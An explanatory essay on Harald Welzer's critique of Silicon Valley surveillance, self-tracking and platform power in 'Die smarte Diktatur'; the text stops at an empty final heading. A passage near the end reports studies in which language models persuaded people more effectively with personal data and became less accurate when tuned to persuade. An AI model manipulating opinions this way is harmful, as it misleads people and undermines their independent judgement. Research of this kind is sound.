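# Harald Welzer's critique of Silicon Valley, Big Data companies and technological solutionism

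## Who Harald Welzer is and what his book claims

Harald Welzer (born 1958) is a German social psychologist who became known for his research on Nazi perpetrators and later turned to climate, consumption and digital technology. In *Die smarte Diktatur* ("The Smart Dictatorship", 2016), he argued that companies such as Google, Facebook, Apple and Amazon are eroding freedom with data that people hand over themselves. By "smart dictatorship" he means control that grows within a democracy through consumption and data collection, without a coup or open violence. He attributes to these companies a worldview in which social life consists of problems awaiting a technical fix, which the writer Evgeny Morozov had already attacked as "solutionism".

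The book came out six years before ChatGPT and deals with search engines, smartphones and social networks. Later writing extended its critique to AI. Hesse's *Das Zerstörungspotenzial von Big Data* (2020), an article on Big Data, AI and the survival of democracy, uses the book as one of its three main sources. Welzer's essay *Digitalisation as the Colonialisation of Our Living Environment* (2019 or later) opens with a list of AI researchers' own worries, including autonomous weapons and deepfakes.

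### From perpetrators to climate

Welzer came to the subject from years of research on Nazi violence and how Germans remember it, not from computing. He studied sociology, psychology and literature in Hanover. *Opa war kein Nazi* ("Grandpa Wasn't a Nazi", 2002), which he wrote with two colleagues, is about how families remember the Nazi period. In *Täter* ("Perpetrators", 2005) he asked how normal people become mass murderers. For *Soldaten* (2011) he and the historian Sönke Neitzel studied secret wartime transcripts of German prisoners of war talking about fighting and killing.

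By then he had moved towards ecology with *Klimakriege* ("Climate Wars", 2008), about what people will kill for in the 21st century. The author's note to his *Deutschland als Zukunft von gestern* lists a chair in "transformation design" at Flensburg and a seat on the federal government's council for sustainable development, so Welzer, who had announced a new type of dictatorship, was also advising the state he thought was in danger.

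Welzer co-founded and directs Futurzwei, a foundation named after the German future perfect tense. He explained the reason for it in September 2021, in a public conversation with Stefan Brink, then data protection commissioner of Baden-Württemberg, transcribed in LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Vom Follower zum mündigen Bürger* (2021). Welzer said that environmental groups had been issuing warnings for fifty years and that the warnings had lost their effect. Futurzwei therefore collects stories of people who already do things differently, such as clothing makers who produce sustainably in Germany against every consultant's advice. It had several hundred such stories by 2021.

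*Die smarte Diktatur* fits poorly with that programme because its tone is highly alarmed. Welzer more or less conceded this in the same conversation, saying that the argument was in places "not very differentiated" and that he had wanted to show what the technology made possible. His working life shows a similar tension. Wanzeck (2017), in *Ein Spaziergang mit ... Harald Welzer*, met him between evening appearances in two Franconian towns and remarked that this critic of manic mobility was always on the road.

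### People in hiding

The idea for the book came from research Welzer and his colleagues had been doing on how persecuted people survived under the Third Reich, including who hid them and who got them out of the country. He had met some of the survivors. He told Brink he had the "terrible thought" that none of them would have a chance today, because everything about them would have been known before any of it became dangerous. Survival had depended on secrecy and conspiracy, and he thinks both are gone. The first chapter opens with a summary in which he already promises to explain why nobody can save the persecuted any more, so this was not hindsight from 2021.

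The dedication begins "To the memory of Cioma", and a section of that first chapter is headed "Schönhaus". Cioma Schönhaus was a young Jewish graphic artist in Berlin. The Nazis deported his parents in 1942 and murdered them, while he stayed behind as a worker in an arms factory. He then went underground and forged identity papers for other Jews in hiding. He took real papers that sympathetic Germans had given up, swapped the photograph and redrew the missing part of the official stamp with a brush. In 1943, with the police looking for him, he cycled to the Swiss border with papers he had forged for himself, and got across. He told the story in a memoir, *Der Passfälscher* (2004), and died in 2015, a year before Welzer's book appeared.

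His case helps explain Welzer's idea. A forged pass worked because the policeman at the checkpoint could check only the paper. An officer who can look up the number, the face and last week's phone locations will not be fooled by a well-painted stamp. In the 2021 conversation Welzer recommended Andreas Eschbach's novel *NSA*, set in a Nazi Germany that already has the internet. It opens with officials tracking down people in hiding by comparing each household's food purchases with its number of registered residents.

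The first half of this argument seems strong. Records outlast the governments under which people gave them up, and a population that has been open for twenty years cannot become secretive in the week after a coup. The claim that nobody could hide is harder to defend. Undocumented migrants live for years in closely administered European cities, and encryption gives helpers a way to communicate that the rescuers of 1943 never had. It would be more careful to say that hiding has become much harder and needs preparation that most people have never made. That is still a serious claim, but it concerns what a future regime could do with the data, whereas the book's title refers to something already under way. Welzer therefore also needs to argue that totalitarianism can arrive without a change of regime.

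### The debate after Snowden

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how widely the agency was collecting people's communications, partly through the big internet companies. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* became the main forum for the debate in Germany because its co-publisher Frank Schirrmacher devoted the arts pages to it. Augstein (2017), in *Reclaim Autonomy*, calls those pages the workbench for a critique of digital modernity. Within days of the first disclosures, the paper ran Hofstetter (2013), *Ein totalitäres System*, which used the word "totalitarian" in a discussion of algorithms in shopping and finance. In February 2014 the poet and essayist Hans Magnus Enzensberger published ten rules for resisting surveillance and exploitation. Enzensberger (2014), in *Defend Yourselves!*, began by advising readers to throw away their mobile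 phones. A week later Christian Lindner, leader of the liberal FDP, called the advice as elegant as it was naive (Lindner (2014), in *LINDNER-Gastbeitrag für die „Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, treats it as satire). Welzer joined in with a guest essay that took up Enzensberger's idea of unplugging. Schirrmacher died that June, and some obituaries criticised his method. In *Von Habermas zu Schirrmacher* (2014), published in Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik, Albrecht von Lucke credited him with making the arts pages political but complained of a "jargon of apocalypse".

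Others had raised the alarm and used the word "totalitarian" before Welzer's book came out, and von Lucke's complaint about tone could be made against Welzer too. Welzer added the history of rescue, which shows concretely who is harmed when privacy is lost, and the link to ecology. Most of the other critics had treated surveillance as a legal or technical problem.

### Three terms

Big Data means very large collections of records about behaviour, which computers search for patterns. An online shop compares one customer's purchases with those of millions of others and guesses what that customer will buy next. A single receipt is almost useless without others to compare it with. Heiko Maas, then Germany's justice minister, described the practice in a 2014 draft charter of digital rights that Augstein quotes as turning analyses of past behaviour into forecasts of the future.

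Datafication comes a step earlier and turns everyday conduct, such as sleep, movement or friendship, into records that a company can store and analyse. Welzer's example in 2021 was a presenter at a public event whose Apple Watch showed him each morning how well he had slept, and that he had slept better than 94 per cent of other people.

A platform company runs a digital service for searching, trading or communicating, and profits from its position between the people who use it. When someone with a burst pipe searches Google for "plumber", a plumber pays to appear near the top of the page, and Google learns something about the searcher. In the LfDI Baden-Württemberg conversation, Welzer said that Google began with a harmless search algorithm, then sold advertising space beside the results, much as a magazine does. He said that Google later realised, in a precarious phase for the business,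 that its users were giving it far more than it gave them. He called that insight "genius" and "terrible", since people who use a free service end up giving themselves instead of money.

### The book in order

Welzer begins by arguing that the world is "more non-crisis than crisis", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Odo Marquard, because over centuries more and more people have come to live in safety and freedom. He illustrates this with a car accident from his last year at school, when he reversed his orange Beetle, which had an anti-nuclear sticker, into the path of a taxi. The passenger, in suit and tie, called him and his friends left-wing lunatics who belonged in prison. A policeman ordered the man back into the taxi and told him to stop insulting respectable citizens. This shocked Welzer, who had thought the police were always on the wrong side, and taught him that freedom exists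 only where institutions defend it. That lesson underlies his main fear, that the state will grow too weak to protect anyone, whereas much of the post-Snowden debate had treated the state as the threat.

Welzer describes a danger that comes from inside free societies. The people behind it wear no uniforms, look like the reader or the reader's children, and go to the same clubs. They say in a friendly way that they want to improve the world, but never ask whether anyone requested it. Welzer compares them to guests at a party whom everyone assumes somebody else invited. He adds that they may have shaped people's opinions so much that people only believe the opinions are their own. This suggestion is a problem for him because it is nearly impossible to test. If agreement with the companies counts as a sign of manipulation, no survey of contented users could count against his thesis.

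In the first chapter, on surveillance, Welzer then discusses Justine Sacco, a communications executive who posted a joke about AIDS, Africa and being white before an eleven-hour flight from London to Cape Town. While she slept, she became the most discussed person on Twitter. People went to the airport to photograph her, and her employer fired her. The case, which Welzer took from a 2015 *New York Times Magazine* article, illustrates well how quickly a visible life can collapse. It is weaker evidence of a dictatorship, because nobody at Twitter ordered the attack. Other users carried it out, and the company that fired her was an ordinary employer.

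The second chapter is about ecology, including the energy that surveillance consumes and what Welzer calls the *Gewaltschöpfungskette*, a pun that turns the "value chain" behind a smartphone into a chain of violence. In the third, he asks whether capitalism is still capitalism. His answer is "neo-feudalism", an order in which power moves from states and democratic bodies to markets and companies. He argues that scarcity is bad for most people but profitable for whoever controls the scarce thing, and that those who hold both capital and data can keep increasing their lead. The weak are simply unlucky, as under the old feudalism, but the market is now the higher power that determines their luck. The fourth chapter is about freedom, particularly the freedom to give it up. *Selbstentmündigung*, or self-disempowerment, means voluntarily surrendering one's own decisions, usually for convenience,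 and Welzer considers it the defining feature of the age.

The fifth chapter is about consumption and describes a person shrinking into a "small world" of their own recorded preferences. The sixth is the most mocking. Its title, "Welcome to the *Knetozän*", plays on "Anthropocene" and *Knete*, German slang for money. In it, Welzer targets the technology entrepreneurs whom he calls the new heroes, distinguishes trivial from non-trivial problems, and lists eight "transition zones into the totalitarian". A short chapter on images of the future follows, and then one on resistance. Enzensberger wanted people to withdraw, but Welzer gives instructions for disrupting the system, under the heading "More data please!".

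### From consumption to surveillance and back

A causal chain connects these chapters, and Welzer sets it out near the start in one long sentence. He argues that rising emissions come from consumption and "hyperconsumption", which require materials and energy. Companies must get these cheaply to compete globally, so they exhaust both nature and workers. This produces inequality, which leads to conflict, war and terrorism. States respond by working with private companies to increase surveillance. The same apparatus can then target people individually and steer them towards buying more, which uses more energy and material. Welzer ends the sentence with an ellipsis because the chain has returned to its starting point.

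Some of these links are weaker than others. Terrorism has many causes besides cheap raw materials, and governments spied on their citizens long before smartphones. Welzer offered a simpler explanation in 2021: security agencies always tend to expand because one can never know enough about people. If that is right, war and terrorism are hardly needed to explain surveillance.

A shorter loop accounts for most of the surveillance, and it doesn't require a frightened state. Someone buys a pair of running shoes online. The shop keeps a record, other companies add what they know, and the next offers fit the person a little better, so the person buys again and leaves another record. In a heading in the fifth chapter, Welzer calls consumption "the gateway to surveillance". The publisher's description of the book goes too far by equating the two, since someone can buy apples for cash at a market stall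 without leaving a profile, and a secret service can follow a dissident who buys nothing.

The last step of the short loop is its weakest. Personalised advertising might make people buy more in total, or it might mostly move their spending from one seller to another. Surveillance feeds the hyperconsumption that Welzer blames for the ecological damage only in the first case. In the second, people would still lose their privacy, but the digital and ecological halves of his book would be much less connected than he thinks.

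## Optimisation, self-tracking and prediction

The Russian revolutionaries proclaimed a new human being, released from servitude and able to shape his own life. Welzer conceded in the mid-2010s that this project had at least promised something beyond existing conditions. He finds Silicon Valley's promise pitiful by comparison. It offers people only a little more convenience, in lives that are already very convenient, in exchange for giving themselves up. A step counter may help its wearer function better in his existing job, city and economy, but it won't make him a hero or a revolutionary. For Welzer, optimisation means that people improve their performance under conditions that they did not set and no longer discuss.

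He returned to the point in "Demokratie", an essay in *Nach der Revolution*, edited by Beyes, Metelmann and Pias (about 2017). He wrote that nobody had ever had a serious problem turning up the heating, finding a friend's house or buying milk. The excitement reminded him of early enthusiasm for nuclear power, when a Disney television programme introduced Germans to "our friend the atom" and people looked forward to giant steaks from cattle on nuclear-heated pastures.

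This account fits the step counter better than it fits some of the people who run the companies. Hesse describes the transhumanists among them, such as Ray Kurzweil at Google, who expect humans to merge with machines and escape death. In the 2017 essay, Welzer quotes the promise to abolish all diseases and compares it to Mickey Mouse. However flawed the plan, though, people who want to end death are hardly trying to keep things as they are. Welzer's claim holds up better if it is limited to the thermostats and watches the companies were selling at the time.

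Welzer also cited Steve Jobs, Apple's co-founder, for the view that it is not the customer's job to know what he wants, and took this as evidence that the companies do not even hide their intentions. Jobs said almost exactly that when asked what market research had gone into the iPad, according to the *New York Times* in 2011: "None. It's not the consumers' job to know what they want." But he was boasting that he had done without data about customers. He guessed what they would want, and they were free not to buy the result. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, came much closer to the attitude Welzer dislikes when he told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2010 that most people don't want Google to answer their questions: "They want Google to tell them what they should be doing next."

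### Better than 94 per cent

Self-tracking means measuring one's body and habits with devices such as fitness watches. A presenter, for example, tracked his sleep every night with an Apple Watch, which ranked it above that of 94 per cent of other people.

A sleep-tracking watch records signals such as movement and pulse during the night, and software estimates from them how well the wearer slept. This measurement is as harmless as taking a temperature. The software then ranks the wearer's night against those of other users, which gives him information he could not have got from how he felt on waking. The ranking includes only people whose sleep is recorded, and it is purely relative. If every user slept an hour longer, his rank would stay the same, and half the users would still be in the bottom half.

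The man then uses the rank to judge himself. Brink, who was interviewing Welzer, joked that this was a good feeling to start the day with. Welzer replied that the same man would start with a bad feeling if he had slept worse than 94 per cent. He might then change his evenings to improve the number, even if he had woken up rested. The ranking changes what Welzer calls the *Selbstverhältnis*, a person's relation to himself, and it bothers Welzer that nobody decided it should.

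An experiment supports him on this last step. Gavriloff and colleagues (2018), in *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports in people with insomnia*, gave 63 people with insomnia a wrist device and then feedback that had nothing to do with how they had slept. Those who got news of a bad night reported lower mood and more sleepiness during the day than those who got news of a good one. These people already worried about their sleep, so a contented presenter may well react less. And an outside standard is sometimes what a person needs. A diabetic measures her blood sugar because her feelings are a poor guide to it. Welzer's worry applies best where the feeling was the thing that mattered in the first place, as with being rested. (Morozov had already objected that people who track themselves put pressure on those who refuse.)

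### From record to surroundings

A personalised environment is a selection of news, goods and contacts that a company fits to a person's recorded behaviour. Suppose a woman opens a video app on the train and watches a film about baking bread to the end. The app records this, along with the time and the films she skipped, and the company adds the record to her profile. The profile mainly represents her position among millions of users, close to others who watched similar things. Software uses what those others watched next to calculate how likely she is to watch each of several thousand films, and the app puts the most likely ones at the top. The next morning she finds four baking films among the first ten and watches two, which moves her profile further towards baking.

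The two views are weaker evidence than they look, because she chose only from what the app offered. It never offered a film about the Peasants' War, so the record does not show whether she would have preferred one. When a company both predicts a choice and selects the options, its predictions will look more accurate than they are.

Welzer describes most of this loop in the 2017 essay. Algorithms evaluate clicks, register contacts and turn them into what he calls maps of our social existence. To explain how information gets back to users, he borrows an idea from the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who said in a 2015 interview that the decisive thing was to capture the "return channel" for information and manipulate it delicately. The secret police of older dictatorships also collected information, but they could not send each subject an individual selection of information in return. Welzer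 considers the return channel the real innovation, because whoever controls it can influence what people believe they are and what they want to be.

In the fifth chapter of the 2016 book, Welzer calls the self a "redundancy machine" (*Redundanzmaschine*). In communication theory, the redundant part of a message contains nothing new to the receiver. A person whose surroundings consist of her own past choices encounters little that is new to her, and her next choice adds little to the record of her choices. The next headings in the chapter are "The social space that is now only myself" and "My small world".

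Some evidence supports this. Anderson and colleagues (2020), most of them researchers at Spotify, reported in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* that people listened to a narrower range of music when they followed recommendations than when they chose for themselves. People who broadened their listening over time did so by relying less on recommendations. But the researchers also found that people with broad tastes were more likely to stay with the service and to pay for it. A company can therefore have a commercial reason to make the small world larger, which Welzer's image does not allow for.

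### The tower

Hesse reports that Welzer sees the collection of user data as a new form of the panopticon, a prison design by the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Bentham set it out in letters that he sent home from White Russia in 1787, as Nosthoff notes in *Bentham*. The cells form a ring around a tower, from which an inspector can see into every cell without being seen. Prisoners have to assume that someone may be looking, so they behave even when the tower is empty.

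The panopticon and the redundancy machine are hard to reconcile. Bentham's design works only if the prisoners know about the tower, whereas the woman on the train, who watches the baking films because she enjoys them, is more predictable if she forgets that anyone is recording her. Welzer did claim in 2017 that people had long been censoring themselves and said truly private things only after checking who might find out. In 2021 he said nearly the opposite, that because power on a platform is diffuse, people ask what Google could possibly do to them.

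The comparison fits the workplace much better. In the LfDI Baden-Württemberg conversation, Brink described employers who had analysed messages among their staff to work out who was at the centre and whose emails colleagues read late or deleted unread, and then used the result to decide whom to dismiss. Brink called this technically brilliant and grossly illegal. Employees do complain about such things, often with documents to prove them, which Welzer explained by saying that they know exactly who has power over them. Yet when he and his colleagues interviewed people about working from home during the pandemic, surveillance hardly came up. At most, people said they felt they were working more because someone could observe it, which is a mild form of the panopticon effect.

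### Why people go along with it

Until 1992, *Entmündigung* was the German court procedure for declaring an adult unfit to manage his own affairs. Welzer uses *Selbstentmündigung*, or self-disempowerment, to describe people doing this to themselves. His explanation draws on two thinkers who fled the Nazis. The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm argued in *Escape from Freedom* (1941) that modern people, freed from traditional ties, may find freedom so lonely and frightening that they look for someone to submit to. Welzer takes from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt the idea that freedom is a burden as well as a relief, because free people have to answer for what they do. In the mid-2010s he said that intellectuals tend to miss this because they are the ones who live well with freedom. People who follow a device's instructions on when to sleep, how far to walk and what to eat are relieved of some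 of that burden.

Welzer admitted at the time that this did not explain everything. He could understand wanting relief, but people who let a phone order a sausage before they are hungry seemed to him to want total tutelage, and he had no psychological explanation for that.

By 2021 Welzer had a less dramatic account. Most people are busy with work and family, and he thinks academics are wrong to imagine that they constantly look for important information and then act on it. In his view, knowledge and action are loosely connected at best. People know that an app is bad for their privacy and install it anyway, because they don't care. He concludes that more education will not help and that the law has to change.

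Survey evidence suggests that many people accept data collection out of resignation rather than indifference. In *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, Turow, Hennessy and Draper (2015) questioned about 1,500 American adults and classed 58 per cent of them as resigned, meaning that they wanted control over what companies learned about them but believed they had already lost it. Resignation looks like indifference from outside, because both kinds of people click "accept". But resigned people would probably use a real alternative if they had one, and this matters for Welzer's remedy, since a democratic law needs voters who want it.

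The word *Selbstentmündigung* is also problematic, because handing over a decision is not always a surrender. Welzer himself pointed out in 2021 that citizens rightly give up part of their autonomy, for instance by leaving the use of force to the police. But the police answer to courts and parliaments, while a person who lets an app choose the news usually cannot find out how it was chosen. The lack of anyone to hold responsible is therefore what deserves criticism. Convenience alone is a much weaker charge, and the book relies on it heavily.

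### The companies' defence

The companies would say that they give people what they want at a price everyone can pay. In *The Facts About Facebook*, Mark Zuckerberg (2019) argued that a service for everyone has to be affordable for everyone, and that advertising is the best way to achieve this. He added that people who have to see advertisements would rather see relevant ones. That year Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote in the *New York Times* that privacy must not be a luxury for buyers of expensive products, and that Google offered its users clear choices about their data.

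This is a serious argument, and Welzer handled it badly in 2021. Clarissa Henning, relaying the audience's questions, asked whether a choice between giving up data and paying money would favour the already privileged. Welzer said he didn't know, but that the social question always seems to come up just when somebody wants to change something, like the sudden concern for people who could no longer afford their pork steak. Brink then said that Apple leaves its customers' data alone but charges so much for the device that poorer people can't afford the privacy. Welzer replied that in an unequal society there is a social question in everything, and that anyone who cares about it should start somewhere else. That may be a fair answer to some of his opponents, but it doesn't help people who use a free search engine because they couldn't afford a paid one.

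Google's stated mission is to organise the world's information and make it universally accessible. Brink put a similar case to Welzer: knowledge for all, unlimited communication and no gatekeepers. Welzer called this the left-liberal utopia of the early internet, which faded once companies discovered that data were a commodity. Brink replied that the knowledge is still there, so surely it is up to individuals to use it. Welzer answered that individuals always act within infrastructures and laws they did not choose, and that Silicon Valley's libertarian ideology ignores this. He is right about the ideology, but someone who looks up a diagnosis at night still gets the answer. Ecker (2017), in *Harald Welzer*, a review for an Austrian librarians' journal, gave everyday examples of these benefits, including self-help groups whose members live too far apart to meet and students with jobs who would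 otherwise miss much of what they need to know. She thought Welzer went much too far in treating everything analogue as good and everything digital as bad, and noted that Amazon sold his book.

The companies do have results in health. *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation* (Perez et al., 2019), a study that Apple paid for, followed 419,297 Apple Watch wearers. Over about four months, 2,161 of them received a warning of an irregular pulse. The researchers sent 658 of these people a patch that records the heartbeat after they had a video consultation, and 450 returned one that could be analysed. A third of those 450 had atrial fibrillation, which raises the risk of stroke. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether the watch prevented any strokes, but a warning like this is much more useful than a rank for sleep.

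Welzer accepted such uses in 2021. He said that an algorithm for detecting tumours is built on the same principle as one for recognising faces, that digital technology is just a tool, and that a free society has to decide which uses it wants. This was a real change from his 2017 essay, which quoted the philosopher Günther Anders's view that "every device is its use" and illustrated it with traffic cameras. The police found that the recordings also identified the leaders of demonstrations, and then cameras went up in places that had demonstrations but no traffic. The older argument is better here, because a society that approves the tumour detector and bans face recognition has to keep enforcing the ban against people who already own the cameras.

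In 2021 Apple began to require apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and most users refused. This counts against Welzer's view that people don't care. It is also awkward for the companies that had been tracking them, because it suggests that much of the earlier consent depended on not asking users directly.

### Predicting a trait, steering a decision

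According to Welzer's 2017 essay, we do not even know who or what knows more about us than we do. The introduction to Aldenhoff, Edeler and colleagues' *Digitalität und Privatheit* (2019) lists his title among current warnings about digital society, and objects that they tend to assume strong media effects and neglect how differently people use media. Experiments can settle part of this disagreement.

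The best-known study of prediction, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013), used the Facebook likes of more than 58,000 American volunteers, who had also given personal details and taken psychological tests. The researchers reduced the likes to a small number of underlying dimensions and used these to predict each trait. Given one gay and one heterosexual man, their model correctly distinguished them in 88 per cent of cases. The figure was 95 per cent for a Black and a white American, and 85 per cent for a Democrat and a Republican. It was only 60 per cent for whether someone's parents had stayed together until the person was 21, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Few of the gay men had liked anything explicitly gay, so the model must have relied on less obvious signs.

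These figures are for pairs. Gay men were a small minority of the sample, so anyone who had used the model to pick them out of the whole sample would also have picked many heterosexual men. That is far from total predictability, but it would still be dangerous for a person living under a hostile government.

The model predicted traits people already had and was not used to influence anyone. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) tested whether such predictions could influence what people buy, in *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*. They inferred women's extraversion from their Facebook likes, then showed them advertisements for a beauty retailer that either matched or did not match it. Women who saw a matching advertisement were about one and a half times as likely to buy. The extra sales are useful to an advertiser, but the campaign reached about three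 million people and led to only 390 purchases.

Feeds may do more, because people look at them every day. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier et al., 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used the platform more and moved towards conservative positions on several questions. For example, they were about five percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. Their party identification did not change. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, apparently because people kept following the activist accounts they had found through it. This is close to the last step of Welzer's loop, in which the response becomes part of the surroundings. Unlike his small world,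 however, the feed moved people towards something new.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether personal data help to persuade. In the experiment, 900 people debated a social or political question online with either another person or the language model GPT-4. Some of these opponents received details about the participant, such as age, education and party. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that the participant ended up agreeing more with it were 81 per cent higher than in debates between humans without them, though the plausible range ran from 26 to 161 per cent. Without the details, the model had no clear advantage over humans.

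In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with a far larger sample, almost 77,000 people in Britain. A conversation moved people by an average of about nine points on a hundred-point scale, and personalisation accounted for less than one point. Training a model to persuade and instructing it to supply plenty of facts and evidence made much more difference, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The larger study deserves more weight, and it suggests that a company or a party could change many people's opinions while knowing very little about them. However, both experiments took personal details from short questionnaires. Platform companies have years of click data, which might make personalisation more effective.

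## Company power and the charge of dictatorship

In the 2021 LfDI Baden-Württemberg conversation, Welzer said that platform companies could take years of click data without buying it, because nobody had settled who owned this commodity. He called the result a new Manchester, after the city that stands for early industrial capitalism with few rules.

Search companies don't buy the data they collect from users, whereas Manchester's mill owners had to buy their cotton. When someone searches for a cheap flight, the company keeps the query, the route and the time, and the user has no chance to set a price. Welzer wanted politicians to ask who had ever said that companies could appropriate his data. He also claimed that users give Google far more than they get, which is harder to show and more convincing for users as a group than for any one of them. A single search is worth very little to Google,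 while the answer may save the user a hundred euros. The exchange becomes unequal when Google pools billions of searches, because this gives it a market position that no user shares in.

In the 2016 book, Welzer uses words about land, *Raubbau* (ruinous exploitation) and *Landnahme* (land-taking), though he admits that they sound old. Unlike a farmer who loses a field, a man whose flight details Google has copied still has them, but he has lost control over who else does. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court protected that control in its 1983 census judgment, which Brink paraphrased as a right to know what others know about you. Welzer replied that this had long been an illusion.

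He also thought that the secret services had wanted the data as soon as they saw what companies were collecting. He was angry about the phone spyware Pegasus. Germans had only just learned that someone was using it against politicians when they heard that their own security agencies had ordered it too. Brink asked him whether companies or the state were now the greater threat to privacy, and he said there was no good answer. This is hard to reconcile with his book, in which the state is mainly losing power to the companies.

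### Lords and platforms

A medieval lord usually held land and judged the people who lived on it, which gave him both economic and political power over them. Welzer uses "neo-feudalism" to mean the return of something like this. Hesse's summary of the idea lists states, trade unions and associations among those losing power. He thinks the process has been going on for almost a generation, and names privatisation, deregulation and the squandering of public property as its effects.

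This dating is a problem for a case against Silicon Valley, because Google was a small start-up a generation ago. Governments themselves sold off telephone companies and public housing, usually with a parliamentary majority. If states lost power this way, parliaments could take much of it back, and the technology companies mostly benefited from a retreat that governments had chosen.

The feudal comparison works better inside a platform. A trader who sells through Amazon pays it fees, follows its rules, competes with Amazon's own products, and has to appeal to Amazon if it suspends his account. Seraphine Maerz, a contributor to *Autoritarismus* by Gerschewski, Wiebrecht and colleagues (2026), calls platforms quasi-legislators because their decisions about what people can see are neither transparent nor democratically legitimate. Twitter and Facebook shut out Donald Trump after the storming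 of the Capitol in January 2021. Maerz thinks this protected democracy, but points out that owners can use the same power against it. Unlike a serf, though, the trader can leave, even if he loses most of his customers, and Amazon cannot force him to return.

### What Peter Thiel wrote

Near the start of the book, Welzer quotes Walter, a character in Jonathan Franzen's novel *Freedom*. Walter trusts billionaires more than elected governments to protect endangered species, because billionaires and their heirs will have the money to enjoy whatever is left of the planet. Welzer's real-life example of this distrust of majorities is Peter Thiel, who co-founded the payment service PayPal and the data company Palantir and was the first outside investor in Facebook. According to Hesse, who relies on Welzer here, Thiel believes that democracy and freedom are incompatible, favours monopolies, and places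 his political hopes in a single person.

The first of these is accurate. Thiel wrote in *The Education of a Libertarian*, published by Cato Unbound in 2009, that "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." He argued that capitalism is unpopular with the crowd, and that the growth in welfare recipients and the extension of the vote to women had made "capitalist democracy" a contradiction in terms. After protests, he said he did not want to take the vote from anyone but had little hope that voting would make things better.

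Thiel wrote that the fate of the world "may depend on the effort of a single person" who builds the machinery of freedom. Hesse's German version drops the "may" and changes "effort" to "hands", which makes the person sound like a ruler. Thiel seems to have had an inventor in mind, since his next sentence wishes luck to Patri Friedman, who wanted to build floating settlements at sea.

In a 2009 essay, Thiel wrote that he wanted to escape from politics through the internet, outer space or the oceans, though he conceded that an escape online might be "more imaginary than real". That wish to leave the state made him a poor example of a feudal lord taking over its functions. *Peter Thiel and the Authoritarian-Libertarian Alliance for Trump* (Chait, 2016) recounts that he later endorsed Trump at the Republican convention and gave more than a million dollars to help elect him. In 2026 Maerz wrote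 that Thiel's network reached into the vice president's office. Thiel's later conduct fits Welzer's fears much better than the essay does, although he gained this influence by helping politicians win elections.

Thiel set out his views on monopoly in his 2014 book *Zero to One*, and the *Wall Street Journal* printed an extract that year. NBR's *Competition is for losers* (2014) sums up his advice to founders that anyone who wants to create lasting value should try to build a monopoly. Thiel pointed out in Knowledge at Wharton's *Peter Thiel's Notes on Startups* that the provocative title was the *Journal*'s headline. Benton's *Competition Is for Losers* reproduces a passage in which he argues that a successful company earns its monopoly "by solving a unique problem", and that Google had not really competed in search since the early 2000s.

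Thiel meant this as praise, but it weakens the companies' defence that dissatisfied users can go elsewhere. It also explains only how a company gets its monopoly, while Welzer is more interested in how it keeps one. He argues that those who have both capital and data can keep extending their lead, which is plausible for search, where each query helps to improve the next result. He is less convincing when he uses Thiel to show what the industry believes, because Thiel backed Trump in 2016 and few other prominent technology investors did.

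### The argument for a dictatorship

Economic power alone would make these companies large and perhaps harmful monopolies. To get from there to a dictatorship, Welzer needs what he calls informational totalitarianism, the loss of privacy through data that users supply themselves. He made the argument in interviews as well as in the book, and it has roughly these steps:

1. Total rule requires the end of privacy.
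2. Earlier totalitarian regimes had to collect information about people laboriously, with violence and secret police.
3. Users now supply the information themselves, companies only have to harvest it, and governments do not stop them.
4. Resistance to total rule needs secrecy, so people without privacy cannot resist.
5. A society can therefore become totalitarian without a revolution or a change of regime.

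Meixner's lecture *Total vernetzt*, which borrows Welzer's title, quotes the book's statement that privacy is the central obstacle to total rule. Hesse quotes its statement that the dissolution of democracy takes place within democracy.

The weak point is the move from the first step to the last, because total rule could require the end of privacy without following from it. In a village of three hundred, for example, people may all know each other's business and still be able to vote out the mayor.

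Günther Anders tried to close this gap decades earlier. He held that a society which uses listening devices as a matter of course has created the main precondition of totalitarianism, and with it totalitarianism itself, because it gets used to regarding people as something it may expose completely (Maschewski and Nosthoff 2018, *Passivität im Kostüm der Aktivität*). Maschewski and Nosthoff cite Welzer's book as an example of the renewed talk of totalitarianism, which they find unsurprising. They also make Anders's worry more concrete by citing a 2013 prediction by Eric Schmidt of Google and his co-author Jared Cohen. Schmidt and Cohen predicted that authorities might keep a file of "invisible people" who had no mobile phone or social media profile, and subject them to stricter checks at airports. Being visible would then have turned from a habit into a duty, but only a government could impose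 that duty, and a court could strike it down.

The claim that governments do not stop data harvesting has held up poorly. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, two years after the book, and the man who interviewed Welzer in 2021 was in charge of enforcing it in Baden-Württemberg. Enforcement is patchy, but that is a separate problem from a lack of regulation. Welzer also expected in the mid-2010s that people would be objectively forced to pay and book digitally within a few years. Shops in Germany still widely accept cash, although he was right that payment and booking would become more digital. Ecker observed in *Harald Welzer* that Austrian law obliges nobody to own a phone, while banks charge high fees to customers who bank the old way.

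Welzer himself gave a counterexample on resistance in 2021, when he praised Fridays for Future for organising protests through social media with no money and no formal structure. That works in a country where protest is legal. In Hong Kong, Maerz reports, the authorities used facial recognition to record protests and intimidate activists. Visibility helped Fridays for Future but endangered the Hong Kong activists because they lived under different governments.

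### Capacity and use

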